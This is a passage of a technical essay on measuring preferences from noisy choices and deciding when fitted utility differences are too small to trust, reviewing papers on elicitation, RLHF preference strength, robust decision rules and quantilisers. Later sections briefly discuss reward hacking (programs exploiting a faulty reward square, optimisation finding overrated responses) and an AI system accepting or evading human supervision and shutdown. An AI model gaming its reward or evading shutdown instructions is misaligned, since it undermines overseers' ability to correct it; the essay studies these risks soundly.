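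Repeating a question does not help if the threshold is sharp, because choices between options people cannot tell apart then split 50–50 whatever the true difference is. Repetition also does not remove response bias, because the bias shifts every answer in the same direction.

### Fitting utility and noise together

An analyst can ask many different questions about the same outcomes and combine the answers, instead of repeating one question. Chen and Liu do this, and estimate σ along with the utility of every amount of money in the lotteries.

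Searching for the utilities and σ at the same time looks difficult because the choice rule divides one by the other. Working with scaled utilities, meaning utilities divided by σ, avoids this problem. The assumptions about the shape of the utility curve then become simple limits on the scaled utilities, and finding the best fit becomes a convex program. Standard software can solve such a program reliably because it has no false peaks where the search could get stuck.

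The top amount has a utility of 1, so its scaled utility is 1/σ. Suppose the best scaled utilities for $0, $50 and $100 are 0, 12 and 20. Then σ is 1/20, or 0.05, and dividing by 20 gives utilities of 0, 0.6 and 1.

If some allowed utility function explains every answer, the fit pushes σ towards zero, so Chen and Liu set a minimum for it. This can easily happen with a short questionnaire, even if the person makes mistakes. If no allowed function gives the chosen lotteries a higher total expected utility than the rejected ones, the estimate of σ is infinite and the answers give no support for any of the allowed functions.

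### How quickly the error shrinks

With K questions about N evenly spread amounts, Chen and Liu prove that the largest error in scaled utility is of order

1/N + √(N/K)

The 1/N term is the error from drawing straight lines between the amounts. The other term is sampling error, which grows with N because the same answers must determine more values. Asking about more amounts therefore helps only if the number of questions grows faster than the number of amounts. The best N is proportional to the cube root of K, and halving the total error takes eight times as many questions.

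This formula gives a rate and is little help in estimating the error in an actual questionnaire. The full bound contains a constant that grows exponentially with 1/σ. With σ at 0.05 and ten amounts, an analyst would need to ask more than 10³⁵ questions before the bound guaranteed anything useful. Real errors are surely far smaller than the bound, but an analyst can't use the theorem to decide how many questions to ask.

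The rate is also too favourable when N grows, because it holds fixed a number that measures how well the questions cover the combination of amounts they cover worst. That number can be at most 2/(N − 1), since each question shifts a limited amount of probability among all the outcomes. Allowing for this raises the sampling term in the bound to at least the order of N/√K, and halving the total then takes at least sixteen times as many questions.

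### Choosing the next question

A set of questions can leave very different utilities possible, however often the person answers them. Suppose every question offers $50 for certain against a coin toss between $0 and $100. The answers then depend only on the scaled utility of $50 minus half that of $100. If the utility of $50 is 0.6 and σ is 0.05, the scaled utilities are 12 and 20, and the difference is 2. If the utility is 0.7 and σ is 0.1, they are 7 and 10, and the difference is again 2, so repeating the question cannot distinguish the two cases.

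Chen and Liu suggest a rule for filling such gaps. They represent each question by how much more likely each amount is under one lottery than under the other. The next question should differ as much as possible from the earlier ones in the combination of amounts they have covered least. They also propose working in rounds. With N amounts on the current list, the analyst asks N − 1 questions as different from one another as possible, then one that introduces a new amount, perhaps in the middle of the widest gap. Starting from three amounts, completing the tenth round, when the list has 12, takes 75 questions in total.

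Under this plan, K grows with the square of N, so N/√K doesn't shrink. The corrected bound therefore doesn't prove that the fitted function approaches the true one, although the fitted function may still do so.

The rule also has a practical weakness in that it ignores how the person is likely to answer. In the example with $0, $50 and $100, it would ask the person to choose between $0 for certain and a gamble with a one-third chance of $50 and a two-thirds chance of $100. The gamble is so clearly better that, with σ at 0.05, the model predicts a mistake about once in 30 million answers, so the analyst would learn almost nothing by asking. Offering $50 against a 60% chance of $100 would be much more useful. Even a rough estimate of the person's utilities would help avoid questions with obvious answers, though Chen and Liu present it as an advantage that their rule doesn't depend on such estimates.

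### Testing the method on a simulated person

Chen and Liu tested their method on a simulated investor with a known utility function for amounts up to $100,000. They set σ to 10 on a scale where the best and worst outcomes differ by only 1. Even offered a choice between $100,000 and nothing, this investor takes the money only 52.5% of the time. By the formula for repetition, establishing that the investor prefers $100,000 to nothing would take about 1,500 answers. Real people are far more consistent, so the results are a poor guide to how many questions a real person would have to answer.

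In one test, with 50 amounts and up to 5,000 questions, estimating σ gave a much smaller error in scaled utility than fixing it at 1 or 100. The true scaled utility of the top amount was 0.1. Fixing σ at 1 makes the fitted value 1, an error of 0.9 that more data cannot remove. The test therefore shows that a wrong σ gives the wrong scale, but it does not show how much a wrong σ harms the ranking of lotteries.

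In another test, assuming more about the curve's shape reduced the error faster. The assumptions were that utility rises with money and flattens out, and both were true of this investor. For a person who likes some risks, the same assumptions would introduce an error that more answers wouldn't fix.

A third test compared question sets that covered every combination of 200 amounts with sets that left gaps. After 1,000 questions, the largest error averaged 0.154 with full coverage and 0.236 with gaps. Full coverage helped, but both averages were higher than the largest error of a flat line at zero, which treats all amounts as equally good. The true scaled function runs only from 0 to 0.1, so the flat line's largest error would be 0.1.

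### Is the resulting choice robust?

Chen and Liu use the fitted function to choose an investment portfolio. They conclude that the choice is robust to both response error and estimation error, but each claim is true only in a narrow sense.

For response error, they score each portfolio by the level that its expected utility plus a random error will exceed with, say, 95% probability. The error has the same distribution for every portfolio, so this lowers every score by the same amount and can't change the order. With σ at 0.05, the reduction is about 0.055, so portfolios with fitted utilities of 0.62 and 0.60 score 0.565 and 0.545. The unchanged order follows directly from assuming that the error is additive and independent of the lottery, and it would hold even if the utility function were badly wrong.

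One way to handle estimation error is to consider every allowed function that fits the answers equally well and score each portfolio by the lowest value any of them gives. These functions all have the same utilities at the amounts in the questionnaire and differ only in between. The one with straight segments is the lowest everywhere, so it gives the worst case for every portfolio. This method covers uncertainty about the curve between those amounts, but it treats the fitted utilities at those amounts as exact.

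So neither score protects against the optimizer's curse, which comes from sampling error in those values. Chen and Liu suggest that future work could use their error bounds to build a wider set of plausible functions, which would at least allow for this error.

### Decisions that reveal a trade-off

Easy decisions often reveal little about a person's preferences. *Uncertain Decisions Facilitate Better Preference Learning* (Laidlaw and Russell, 2021) gives the example of a doctor deciding whether to treat patients for a heart attack. Let c be the loss from treating someone who isn't having one, and 1 − c the loss from failing to treat someone who is. The best policy is to treat whenever the probability of a heart attack is at least c.

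If the doctor treats a patient with a 12% probability but not one with 8%, then c is between 0.08 and 0.12. If tests always gave a definite answer, every sensible doctor would make the same decisions, and nobody could learn c by watching them.

Laidlaw and Russell prove that estimating c to within ε, with probability at least 1 − δ, takes no more than about ln(2/δ)/(pε) decisions, where p measures how common cases near the doctor's switching point are. If the probabilities are spread evenly from 0 to 1, p is 1, and getting within 0.01 with 95% confidence takes about 370 decisions. If cases near the switching point are a tenth as common, it takes ten times as many. They also prove that no method can improve on this by more than a constant factor.

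Ten times the precision requires only ten times as many decisions, rather than the hundred times as many required with noisy answers, because this theorem assumes that the doctor makes no random errors. Laidlaw and Russell also allow for doctors who consistently ignore some of the evidence. If the analyst doesn't know which evidence they ignore, the number of decisions needed can again grow with the square of the precision.

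Under the noisy choice rule, each answer is still most informative when the person is close to indifferent. The information an answer provides about the size of the utility gap is proportional to P(1 − P), where P is the chance of choosing the better option. An answer to a question that the person gets right 95% of the time provides about a fifth as much information as an answer to a near-tie. But response bias also has its greatest effect on near-ties, so a questioner who concentrates on them has to be especially careful about order and wording.

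Early in a questionnaire, the ideal question is one that the person can answer easily but the analyst can't yet predict. Suppose the analyst has two equally likely candidate utility functions. If both predict a near-tie between options X and Y, the answer won't help the analyst choose between the functions. If one predicts that the person will pick X 95% of the time and the other predicts the same for Y, the answer provides 0.71 bits of information out of a possible 1. If the predictions are only 75% each way, it provides 0.19 bits.

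*Asking Easy Questions* (2019) applies this idea, called information gain, to teaching robots what people want. Each participant compared pairs of robot movements, with 15 questions chosen by information gain and 15 by an older method designed to rule out as many candidate functions as possible. Participants could tell the options apart more often with information gain, and the difference was significant in both computer simulations.

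The advantage shrinks as the estimate improves. Once the remaining candidate utility functions differ by less than the discrimination threshold, every question that could separate them is hard for the person to answer.

### Coarser questions

A questionnaire can avoid asking for distinctions that people can't make. If Bangkok has a utility of 0.75 and σ is 0.05, a person choosing between Bangkok and a 76% chance of Cardiff picks the better option about 55% of the time. If the questions use only multiples of ten per cent, the closest gambles are 70% and 80%, and the person picks the better option 73% of the time.

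In *Fast and Simple Adaptive Elicitations*, Bertani, Diecidue and colleagues used simulations to test a method that chooses each question based on earlier answers. The method keeps an upper and a lower limit on the curve being measured. Each question targets the middle of the gap at the point where the limits are furthest apart, and questioning stops when the gap is below 0.1 everywhere. For a utility curve taken from an earlier experiment, this took 10 questions, and the average error was 0.018.

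In simulations that estimated curves for how heavily people weight probabilities, a coarser grid of tenths instead of percentage points required more questions, and the extra answers made the results slightly more accurate. The simulated people made no mistakes, so the results show that a coarse grid needn't reduce accuracy, but not how much it helps people who do make mistakes.

Bertani and colleagues also simulated 10,000 error-prone respondents in each of 28 settings, and added three or five questions to check earlier answers. The checks helped mainly when mistakes were common and equally likely on every question. Five checks helped only slightly more than three. The researchers caution that people can make mistakes on the checks too.

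Longer questionnaires may also tire people. In a supplementary online experiment, 60 people first answered questions that measured how much they valued extra money, using Wakker and Deneffe's method. These questions did not improve predictions of their later choices and may have made the predictions slightly worse, though the difference was not significant. For the small sums involved, the average person's utility was close to a straight line, so the extra questions could add little information.

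### Extreme outcomes

The number of answers needed scales with 1/Δ², so far fewer are needed when the difference Δ is larger. Two lotteries often share most of their outcomes, and asking only about the outcomes that differ increases Δ. If two coin-toss lotteries pay the same on tails, asking only about the prizes on heads doubles Δ and needs a quarter as many answers. If two options differ only in a 1-in-1,000 event, asking about what happens in that event multiplies Δ by 1,000.

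This relies on the independence condition, which people often violate, as in Allais's example. When they do, the simpler question gets a more precise answer, but not the one they would give to the original question.

When outcomes differ greatly in severity, a questioner can compare them through a chain of intermediate outcomes. Suppose a mild injury is 1/100,000 as bad as death. On a scale from death to full health with σ at 0.05, 500 answers about the injury would give a standard error of 0.0045, which is 450 times the quantity being measured.

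Now suppose there are four outcomes in between, each a tenth as bad as the next. For each neighbouring pair, the questioner asks what chance of the worse outcome is as bad as the milder one for certain, and each answer should be close to 10%. If σ is 5% of the range within each question, 100 answers per pair give a relative error of about 10%. Multiplying the five estimates together gives a relative error of about 22%, still with 500 answers in total.

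The gain depends on people judging mild outcomes more finely than severe ones, in proportion to the stakes of each question. That is plausible, but the true improvement could be smaller. Bias also multiplies along the chain. If people overstate the right probability by 20% at every link, the final figure is 2.5 times the correct value. To check for bias, an analyst can ask a question that skips a link and see whether the answer matches the product of the two answers it replaces.

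### Letting people say "about equal"

Some questionnaires let people say that two options are about equal. A common model of these answers adds a minimum perceivable difference, δ. The person picks X with probability 1/(1 + exp((δ − Δ)/σ)), picks Y with probability 1/(1 + exp((δ + Δ)/σ)), and otherwise says "about equal". If δ is 1.1σ, the same size as the 75% threshold, people say "about equal" half the time when the options are exactly equal.

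We can compare one such answer with a forced choice by how precisely each measures the true difference, treating δ and σ as known.

| True difference | Value of one answer, in forced choices |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1.1 |
| σ | 1.4 |
| 2σ | 2.0 |
| 3σ | 2.5 |

Offering an "about equal" option helps least with near-ties. When people can choose freely between "X", "Y" and "about equal", the gain for exactly equal options is at most 19% for any δ. If people say "about equal" 80% of the time in such cases, each answer is worth 0.65 of a forced choice, because the "about equal" answers hide slight leanings that a forced choice would reveal. The gain is larger for clear preferences, because the share of "about equal" answers still changes as the better option's lead grows from 2σ to 4σ, while in a forced choice people almost always pick the better option at either lead.

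The case for allowing an "about equal" answer is stronger when the threshold is sharp, because a forced choice within the threshold is then pure chance, while "about equal" correctly indicates that the gap is small.

*Learning Reward Functions from Scale Feedback* (2021) compared questions that included an "about equal" option with a scale on which people showed how strongly they preferred one robot movement to another. People found the questions with the option slightly but consistently easier than the scale. The robot's resulting performance did not differ significantly between the two methods.

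### Response times

People tend to decide faster when they have a stronger preference, so response times may give extra information about the size of a utility gap. But response times also depend on how fast the person generally is and how long the question takes to read.

*ResponseRank* (Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues, 2025) compares response times only within similar groups of answers, such as those from one person. It ranks each group's answers from fastest to slowest and fits a utility function in which faster choices tend to have larger utility gaps between the options. The method uses only the order of the times, so it doesn't need a formula linking seconds to utility.

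In simulations, a model that used response times as well as choices needed 61–83% as much data to match one that used choices alone. The simulated people did answer faster when the gap between the options was larger. Shuffling the response times removed most of the benefit.

Real response times did not help when Kaufmann and colleagues tested the method on the MultiPref dataset. They suspect the recorded times were misleading because annotators also had to rate the strength of their preference and justify it.

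Agreement between annotators worked better as a sign of preference strength. Using it raised the RewardBench 2 score by 3 percentage points and could match ordinary training with about 30% fewer pairs. But measuring agreement takes several judgements per pair, and the experiment did not test whether using those judgements on new pairs would have helped more. Agreement between people also isn't the same as the strength of one person's preference.

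Response times could mislead when one lottery dominates the other. People would probably choose the dominant lottery quickly even if it were only slightly better, so a method that treats faster choices as a sign of stronger preference would overestimate the difference in utility.

### Judgements of strength

People can also say directly how strong a preference is. In the MultiPref experiment, using annotators' own labels of "slight" or "clear" raised the RewardBench 2 score by 0.6 points, which was not statistically significant. People may use such labels differently, and two categories give little detail.

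In *Adaptive Margin RLHF via Preference over Preferences*, Chittepu, Singhal and colleagues (2025) instead ask which of two preferences is stronger. If someone prefers A to B more strongly than C to D, then A's utility exceeds B's by more than C's exceeds D's. Training then pushes the first gap to be larger than the second.

GPT-4.1 compared the strength of preferences from a set of 5,000. A language model trained on these comparisons gave better responses than one trained with ordinary DPO 62.2% of the time, according to a separate reward model. The best alternative, which used numerical ratings to set the gaps, won 56.9% of the time. On AlpacaEval 2, the length-adjusted win rates were much closer, at 11.1% and 10.4%. The experiment doesn't show how reliably people can judge the strength of preferences, because GPT-4.1 made the judgements.

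A variant that compared every preference with weaker ones predicted which response was better with 80% accuracy, against about 72% for the best alternative. But the accuracy didn't fall when Chittepu and colleagues replaced the strength labels with random ones, so the gain probably came from giving weak preferences more weight in training. This variant got more close pairs right but more clear pairs wrong. Its responses were also worse than those of the version that compared preferences at random, with a win rate of 57.8% against 62.4% when the labels came from numerical ratings.

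An ordinary choice between lotteries can reveal the same information. Under expected utility, a person whose preference for A over B is stronger than their preference for C over D should choose a coin toss between A and D over one between B and C. An analyst could ask both questions and see whether the answers agree. But if the two preferences are almost equally strong, the coin tosses will be almost equally attractive, and choosing between them may be just as hard as comparing the preferences directly.

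## How should a system decide when the fitted difference is too small to trust?

Suppose a system can keep the status quo, S, or switch to A or B. The fitted utilities are 0.50 ± 0.01 for S, 0.56 ± 0.02 for A and 0.60 ± 0.15 for B. B has the highest estimate, but its lead of 0.04 over A is below the illustrative discrimination threshold of 0.055 and much smaller than the uncertainty about B.

Five common decision rules give three different answers:

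| Rule | S | A | B | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest estimate | 0.50 | 0.56 | 0.60 | B |
| Best worst case | 0.49 | 0.54 | 0.45 | A |
| Smallest possible regret | 0.26 | 0.21 | 0.13 | B |
| Highest estimate after shrinking towards a prior | 0.50 | 0.552 | 0.51 | A |
| Switch only for a gain above 0.12 | – | 0.06 | 0.10 | S |

Each ± is a firm limit in the worst-case and regret rows and a standard deviation in the shrinkage row. The shrinkage calculation also assumes that options like these have an average utility of 0.50, with a standard deviation of 0.05.

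### Averaging over possible utilities

*Making Rational Decisions using Adaptive Utility Elicitation* (Chajewska, Koller and Parr, 2000) treats a person's utility function as uncertain. The system starts with a probability distribution based on other people's utilities, updates it with the person's answers, and chooses the option with the highest expected utility averaged over that distribution.

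A lottery's expected utility is a weighted sum of its outcomes' utilities, so this is the same as using the average utility of each outcome. Uncertainty alone doesn't count against an option. If B's average were still 0.60 after the update, the system would choose B no matter how wide the distribution was.

The caution in the example comes from the prior. If the prior has standard deviation τ and the estimate has standard error s, the updated figure keeps a fraction τ²/(τ² + s²) of the estimate's distance from the prior average. A keeps 86% of its lead of 0.06, while B keeps 10% of its lead of 0.10. The noisiest estimates shrink most toward the prior average, which also counteracts the optimizer's curse.

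Chajewska and colleagues tested their method on the utilities of 51 pregnant women considering prenatal tests. The decision had 108 possible outcomes, far too many to ask each woman about, so the system asked whichever question was expected to improve the decision most and stopped when the expected loss was small enough.

With the stricter of two stopping rules, the system asked an average of 5.9 to 9 questions, depending on the mother's age, and the average loss was between 0.001 and 0.015. With the looser rule, it asked an average of 2.3 to 3.9 questions and the average loss was between 0.01 and 0.04, but the largest loss was 0.28.

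Most of these questions were easy. The first was on average 0.41 away from the woman's point of indifference, and the third was 0.13 away. With a noise scale of 0.05, people would answer wrongly about 0.03% of the time at a distance of 0.41 and 7% of the time at 0.13. But the method does not allow for mistakes, so one wrong answer can eliminate the true utility function.

A wrong prior is the bigger worry. In the example, the system would choose B if the prior's standard deviation were above about 0.18 instead of 0.05, or if its average were above about 0.555 instead of 0.50. A prior based on other people also pulls the estimates for someone with unusual values towards the average, most strongly where their own answers provide the least information. Chajewska and colleagues suggest using several distributions to represent distinct groups of people, but 51 women were too few to fit them reliably.

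### Planning for the worst case

Preference robust optimisation needs no prior. It keeps every utility function that fits the person's answers and chooses the option whose lowest expected utility across those functions is highest. In *Multi-Attribute Utility Preference Robust Optimization*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2023) credit Armbruster and Delage with the first comprehensive treatment, including a proof that standard software can solve many such problems as linear programs. Wu and colleagues extend the method to outcomes with several attributes, such as the measures of quality of life used in health care.

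This covers more uncertainty than Chen and Liu's worst case, which varied only the curve between the amounts in the questionnaire. But if a person's answers contradict each other, there may be no utility function that fits them all. Armbruster and Delage therefore also provide an allowance for inconsistent answers.

*Robust Active Preference Elicitation* (Vayanos, Ye and colleagues, 2020) lets each answer be wrong by some amount of utility and caps the total across all answers. With a cap of 0.1, a person could choose an option that is 0.1 worse once, or make ten mistakes of 0.01 each. This is more realistic than allowing a fixed number of mistakes of any size, because people mostly make mistakes when the options are nearly equal.

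The cap is hard to set. If the random error in each option's utility has a standard deviation of 0.05, the formula that Vayanos and colleagues suggest gives a cap of about 0.37 for ten questions at 95% confidence. That cap would allow a single answer to be wrong by more than a third of the distance between the worst and best outcomes. A tighter cap leaves fewer utility functions to guard against but is more likely to exclude the true one.

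Vayanos and colleagues also choose the questions that most raise the guaranteed utility of the final choice. Their motivating example is a Los Angeles agency that has to choose a policy for allocating scarce housing to homeless people. In simulations, they scaled the guaranteed utility from 0, for a choice made without any questions, to 1, for a choice made with full knowledge. Ten questions chosen this way raised it to 0.91, compared with 0.54 for random questions and at most 0.50 for four earlier methods.

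The actual choices improved much less than the guarantee did. After ten questions, the chosen option's true rank was 4.3 on average, slightly worse than the best earlier method's 4.0.

Vayanos and colleagues also prove that if the system can blend options in any proportion, as an investor can, no set of questions raises the worst-case guarantee. The right blend already guarantees as much as the system could achieve if it knew that the worst plausible utility function was the true one. Real answers may still help, since they can be more informative than the least helpful ones.

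### Minimax regret

Minimax regret means choosing the option with the smallest worst-case regret, where regret is the utility a person loses by not having the better option. Choosing A could mean a regret of 0.21, because A could be worth as little as 0.54 while B is worth 0.75. Choosing B could mean a regret of 0.13, because B could be worth 0.45 while A is worth 0.58, so B is the minimax-regret choice. Wang and Boutilier use this rule with standard-gamble questions in *Incremental Utility Elicitation with the Minimax Regret Decision Criterion*, choosing each question to reduce the possible regret as quickly as they can.

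Minimax regret, which many people see as a less pessimistic alternative to the worst-case rule, can ignore uncertainty completely. Between two options with separate ranges, it always picks the one with the higher midpoint, because widening either range adds the same amount to both regrets. If B were 0.60 ± 0.40, the regret would be 0.46 for choosing A and 0.38 for choosing B, so the rule would still choose B.

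An option that nobody would choose can also change the result. Suppose we add C, with a utility of 0.45 ± 0.35. C could be worth as much as 0.80, which raises A's regret to 0.26 and B's to 0.35, so the rule now chooses A. A seller who wanted the system to buy A could therefore add C as a decoy.

In another simulation, Vayanos and colleagues compared the two rules. Optimising for worst-case utility gave a guaranteed utility of 0.84 and a possible regret of 0.58, while optimising for regret gave a guaranteed utility of 0.75 and a possible regret of 0.53. The regret rule also took more computation. It achieved a better average true rank than the best earlier method (1.7 compared with 1.95), though on smaller problems than in the worst-case tests.

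### The choice of scale

Each of these rules compares utilities across different utility functions, so the result depends on which outcomes have the same value in all of them. For example, suppose a patient's health condition has a utility between 0.5 and 0.9, on a scale from death at 0 to full health at 1, and an operation has a 60% chance of curing the patient completely and a 40% chance of killing them.

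The operation is worth 0.6 under every utility function, because its only possible outcomes are the two endpoints. The condition could be worth as little as 0.5, so the worst-case rule recommends the operation, even though the rule is meant to be cautious.

If death stays at 0 but the current condition is set at 1, full health is worth between 1.11 and 2. The operation could then be worth as little as 0.67, so the worst-case rule recommends leaving the condition alone, even though the possible preferences are the same in both cases.

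The other rules have this problem too. Suppose the chance of a cure is 67%, and utilities of 0.5 and 0.9 for the condition are equally likely. Averaging and minimax regret both recommend leaving the condition alone on the first scale but operating on the second.

The patient's choices can't show which scale is right, because they determine utilities only up to a choice of zero point and unit. Wu and colleagues follow the usual convention of fixing the worst and best outcomes at 0 and 1, while Vayanos and colleagues mention the alternative of fixing the value of a benchmark option. In high-stakes decisions, an analyst should at least check whether the recommendation changes with the scale.

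### Requiring a minimum gain

A simpler rule is to keep the status quo unless the fitted gain is large enough. A fixed minimum of 0.12 rejects both alternatives in the example, regardless of how precisely each gain is estimated. A's gain of 0.06 is about 2.7 times its standard error, while B's gain of 0.10 is only about 0.7 times its own. Requiring a gain of at least two standard errors would select A.

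A system should use the error in the difference between the two options' expected utilities. Suppose Bangkok's utility is between 0.65 and 0.85, with Cardiff at 1 and Amsterdam at 0. Lottery X gives equal chances of Bangkok and Cardiff. Lottery Y gives a 50% chance of Bangkok, a 48% chance of Cardiff and a 2% chance of Amsterdam. X is worth between 0.825 and 0.925, and Y between 0.805 and 0.905. The ranges overlap, but X is better by exactly 0.02 whatever Bangkok is worth, so a system that treated the lotteries as tied would give up a certain gain in expected utility.

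Requiring a minimum gain also keeps a bad status quo in place. If S carried a 6% risk of catastrophe and an alternative removed that risk, a threshold of 0.12 would rule out the alternative even if both figures were exact.

The small improvements a system rejects can also add up. With a minimum difference of 0.055, a system would reject ten successive improvements worth 0.05 each, although it would accept all ten as a package worth 0.5. If it instead switched freely between options within 0.055 of each other, ten switches could lose 0.5. Keeping the current option when differences are below the minimum prevents these losses, but the system has to compare whole plans to avoid missing the combined improvement.

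### Quantilisers

Other approaches limit how hard the system optimises. A quantiliser starts with a base distribution of actions, such as those a person would ordinarily take. It ranks them by fitted utility and picks one at random from a top share, such as the top 10%. Jessica Taylor proposed the idea in a paper announced in the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's post *New paper* (2015). The post describes a program that tries to make money on the stock market and gives no weight to whether it causes a crash.

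A quantiliser that picks from the top share q of ordinary actions can make any action at most 1/q times as likely as it ordinarily is. If ordinary actions have an expected hidden harm of c, the quantiliser's expected hidden harm is at most c/q, even if nobody can detect which actions are harmful.

In the earlier best-of-N example, 1 response in 2,500 was overrated and truly worth 0.45 less than the rest. A quantiliser using the top 10% would pick an overrated response 0.4% of the time and lose about 0.002 on average. A system that found and chose the highest-scoring response of all would lose the full 0.45.

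When extreme errors are rarer, the protection loses a lot of utility. The table uses the earlier example of a million options, where true utilities and errors are both normally distributed with equal variance.

| Selection rule | Average true gain, in standard errors | Largest increase in any option's probability |
|---|---|---|
| Random choice from the top 10% | 1.2 | 10 times |
| Random choice from the top 1% | 1.9 | 100 times |
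| Random choice from the top 0.1% | 2.4 | 1,000 times |
| Highest fitted utility | 3.4 | 1,000,000 times |

*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) rejects quantilisers, arguing that they limit all of a system's planning and are unlikely to be worth the loss in performance. *MONA* (2025) adds that it is hard to judge what counts as good enough.

Quantilisers also do not account for how uncertain each estimate is. Suppose the base distribution in the three-option example is 98% S, 1% A and 1% B. A quantiliser using the top 10% would choose S 80% of the time and A and B 10% each, so it would pick the doubtful B as often as the well-measured A. The guarantee weakens over repeated decisions. If the system makes five separate choices from the top 10%, a harmful sequence of actions could become up to 100,000 times as likely as under the base distribution. Ranking whole plans and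 choosing from the top 10% of those would keep the limit at ten times.

The available test is old and very simple. *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (2017) placed programs in a small grid containing one, two or four good squares, each worth 0.9, and a faulty square that appeared to be worth 1 but was really worth 0. Ordinary learning programs and a quantiliser earned similar apparent rewards. The quantiliser's true reward was much higher, though it varied a lot between runs. With four good squares, choosing at random among the five best-looking squares gives an average true reward of 0.72, while always choosing the best-looking one gives 0.

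### Penalising unfamiliar options

A system can also subtract a penalty from the scores of options that the fitted function is likely to misjudge. *From Curiosity to Caution* trains a small network to predict a reward model's internal features on typical responses. The network makes larger errors on unusual responses, and the system lowers their scores in proportion to the error.

In the paper's main test, a small Llama model generated up to 512 answers to each school maths problem. With the reward model alone, accuracy peaked at 79.3%, then fell to 71.5% when the system chose from all 512 answers. Adding the penalty raised accuracy with 512 answers to 81.1%.

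The penalty alone did well, reaching 80.3%. On a set of difficult reasoning tasks unlike those used to train the network, the reward model alone got 1.7% right, the combination 11.0% and the penalty alone 22.1%. Much of the benefit therefore came from choosing typical answers, and on unfamiliar tasks adding the reward model's scores made the choices worse.

This sort of penalty addresses the large errors that optimisation finds in rare options, but it does little to rank two familiar, nearly tied options correctly. It can also discard good but unusual options. *From Curiosity to Caution* makes this criticism of Huang and colleagues' method, which keeps the overall distribution of selected responses close to the original. MONA similarly argues that distance from a safe starting point may have little to do with risk.

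It is also difficult to choose the strength of the penalty. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (Overman and Bayati, 2026) penalises actions that change several evaluators' scores relative to a cautious baseline, and makes the penalty stronger after harmful outcomes and weaker after harmless ones. This adjustment works only if someone can tell which outcomes were harmful, so it can't correct a long series of losses that are each too small to notice.

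### Incomplete preferences

A system could instead rank one option above another only if every plausible utility function agrees. If the ranges in the example are firm limits, A is better than S, because A is worth at least 0.54 and S at most 0.51. The system can't rank B against either. It can therefore reject S but can't choose between A and B without another rule.

One advantage of this approach over the worst-case, regret and averaging rules is that changing the scale never changes the result. A utility function that ranks A above S still does so when its zero point and unit change.

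A system that freely swapped options it does not rank against each other could go from A to B and then to S, which it ranks below A. The earlier swaps of $102 for a gamble and the gamble for $100 are an example. The system could prevent this by refusing any option it ranks below one it has already held, but it could still lose utility by moving between A and B.

*Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, 2025) argues that systems should allow for people having incomplete preferences. It studies a game in which an AI system learns from a person's choices, then acts, hands the decision to the person or does nothing. The system always accepts supervision from a perfectly rational person, but if the person makes mistakes, it can be relied on to accept supervision only if it accounts for its uncertainty about their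 utility function.

Someone who has to choose between options they can't compare may choose differently each time. Benavoli and colleagues prove that such a person will look irrational to the system, even if all their real preferences are reasonable. The system may then rely less on the person's judgement and more on the fitted function, even though the person has no preference between these options for the function to match. Letting people say that they can't compare the options would avoid this.

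These results are about an idealised game, and the practical benefit may be modest. When Dohmen and Gerasimou let people postpone choices for a small fee, people did so only about 2% of the time. Without a fee, people might say more often that they can't compare two options, but some would probably also say so to avoid effort.

Benavoli and colleagues also suggest giving strict priority to shutdown instructions, so that no gain on a task can outweigh them. This makes sense when the higher priority has clearly separate levels, such as obeying or evading an instruction. It would work badly if the higher priority were a fitted utility function. Two options would almost never have exactly the same value on it, so the lower priority would almost never count, even when the difference on the higher one was only noise.

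### Asking the person

When the system is uncertain which option is better, it can ask the person to choose. In the example, B still has about a 21% chance of being better than A after shrinkage towards the prior. If the person could always tell which was better, letting them choose would raise expected utility by about 0.006 over choosing A.

A real person's choice is noisy. With σ at 0.05, letting them choose once would lower expected utility by about 0.004, because they would often pick B when A was better. With σ at about 0.03, letting them choose would leave expected utility unchanged. The system could instead treat their answer as evidence. A single answer in favour of B would not be enough to change the system's choice, but several independent answers might be.

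A system that values questions one at a time, as Chajewska and colleagues' method does, may stop too early once it allows for noise. It may calculate that no single question is worth asking, even though a series of questions would be. Evaluating every possible series is usually too hard.

Questions also take time and effort. *A POMDP Formulation of Preference Elicitation Problems* points out that a system can safely ignore information about a person's utilities if the effort of getting it outweighs the improvement in the decision. Here, even perfect knowledge of which option is better is worth only 0.006. That justifies many questions if it means a 0.6% chance of avoiding death, but perhaps none if it means 0.6% of the difference between two holidays.

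The system should also consider why the options are hard to separate. B's range is wide, so the system may know too little about it. Asking the person to compare B's outcomes with clearly better and worse ones could narrow the range without making them settle a near-tie. If the fitted utilities were instead 0.560 and 0.561, each accurate to within 0.001, asking the person to choose would be pointless because their answer would be close to random. Choosing the wrong option would lose at most 0.003 in utility, so the system could reasonably pick whichever was easier to reverse.
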